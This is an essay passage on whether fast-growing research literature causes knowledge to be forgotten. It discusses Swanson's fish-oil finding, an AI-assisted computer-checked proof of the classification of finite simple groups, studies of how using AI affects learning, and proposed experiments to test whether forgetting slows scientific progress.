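Edelson's law, which Vinge cited in 2007, concerns knowledge that people never gain because they cannot keep up. Nobody can count the insights people never have, so the law remains untested, but there are clear examples of the problem. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others linked Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation, to thick blood. Apparently nobody had connected the two findings. A later trial found that fish oil helped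 some patients.

Vinge thought people might begin to catch up if progress slowed, although he suspected that biological databases would still fill faster than anyone could analyse them. AI offers a way to catch up without slowing progress, because machines can read everything. But it can also leave human readers further behind by helping researchers write more papers, which in Chu and Evans's account would push readers back towards the classics.

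A mathematical project of October 2026 shows that machines can help preserve a proof few people understand. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Around a hundred mathematicians wrote its proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages, over several decades. Few people ever understood the whole argument, and as they aged, some of them began rewriting it because they feared the knowledge would die with them. In 2012 a team led by Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of one early part, the Feit–Thompson theorem, after six years. On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked proof of the whole classification in 24 days. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

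Anyone with the software can now check the proof without trusting an ageing group of experts. This is strong evidence against the fear that complicated knowledge must decay as its specialists disappear. However, a computer check establishes only that each step follows from earlier ones. People still have to learn the experts' sense of why the argument works and what to try next.

Whether people learn a skill while using AI depends a good deal on how they use it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students given an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely removed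 the harm.

A similar effect appears when people write with AI. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 83% of the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with 11% in each of the other groups. Each group had only 18 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

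Experts can improve by studying what a machine has found. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After AI surpassed the best players, human play improved and became more original. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and showed examples to four grandmasters, all of whom then got better at solving positions that used those ideas. A study of four people with no comparison group is weak evidence, but together with the Go results it suggests that people can learn from a superhuman player when they work through its moves themselves. It is unclear how many people will make that effort when they can ask a machine for the answer.

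### Testing whether forgetting slows progress

Of the three forms of the continuity objection, the brake argument has the most support, but only in the mild version that Judge's account suggests. Large fields seem to absorb a shrinking share of what they publish, but nobody has shown that this slows progress overall, and research was getting harder for other reasons too. The evidence for the harm argument covers only its early steps. People spend less time on each shared topic, but none of these studies links that to weaker trust or cooperation. Measurements could show how much of a culture survives from one decade to the next, but they cannot settle the identity argument, which depends on how much must survive for a society to remain the same one.

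A proper test of the brake argument would need a measure of progress that does not rely on citations, such as crop yields or survival rates for a disease. It would also need to distinguish forgetting from inattention, for example by counting how often researchers unknowingly repeat published work. Each year, experts could use AI search to check a random sample of a field's new results for such repeats.

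If that share stayed steady as the field grew, the result would only be wasted effort, but a rising share could eventually bring progress to a halt. For example, if the share rose from a quarter to a half while output doubled, losses would quadruple.

To test whether forgetting slows progress, researchers could randomly give some teams an AI assistant that points out relevant earlier work and give the others an equally capable assistant without that function. If forgetting does slow progress, the teams with the reminders should advance faster over several years, and their lead should be widest in the fields that publish the most.
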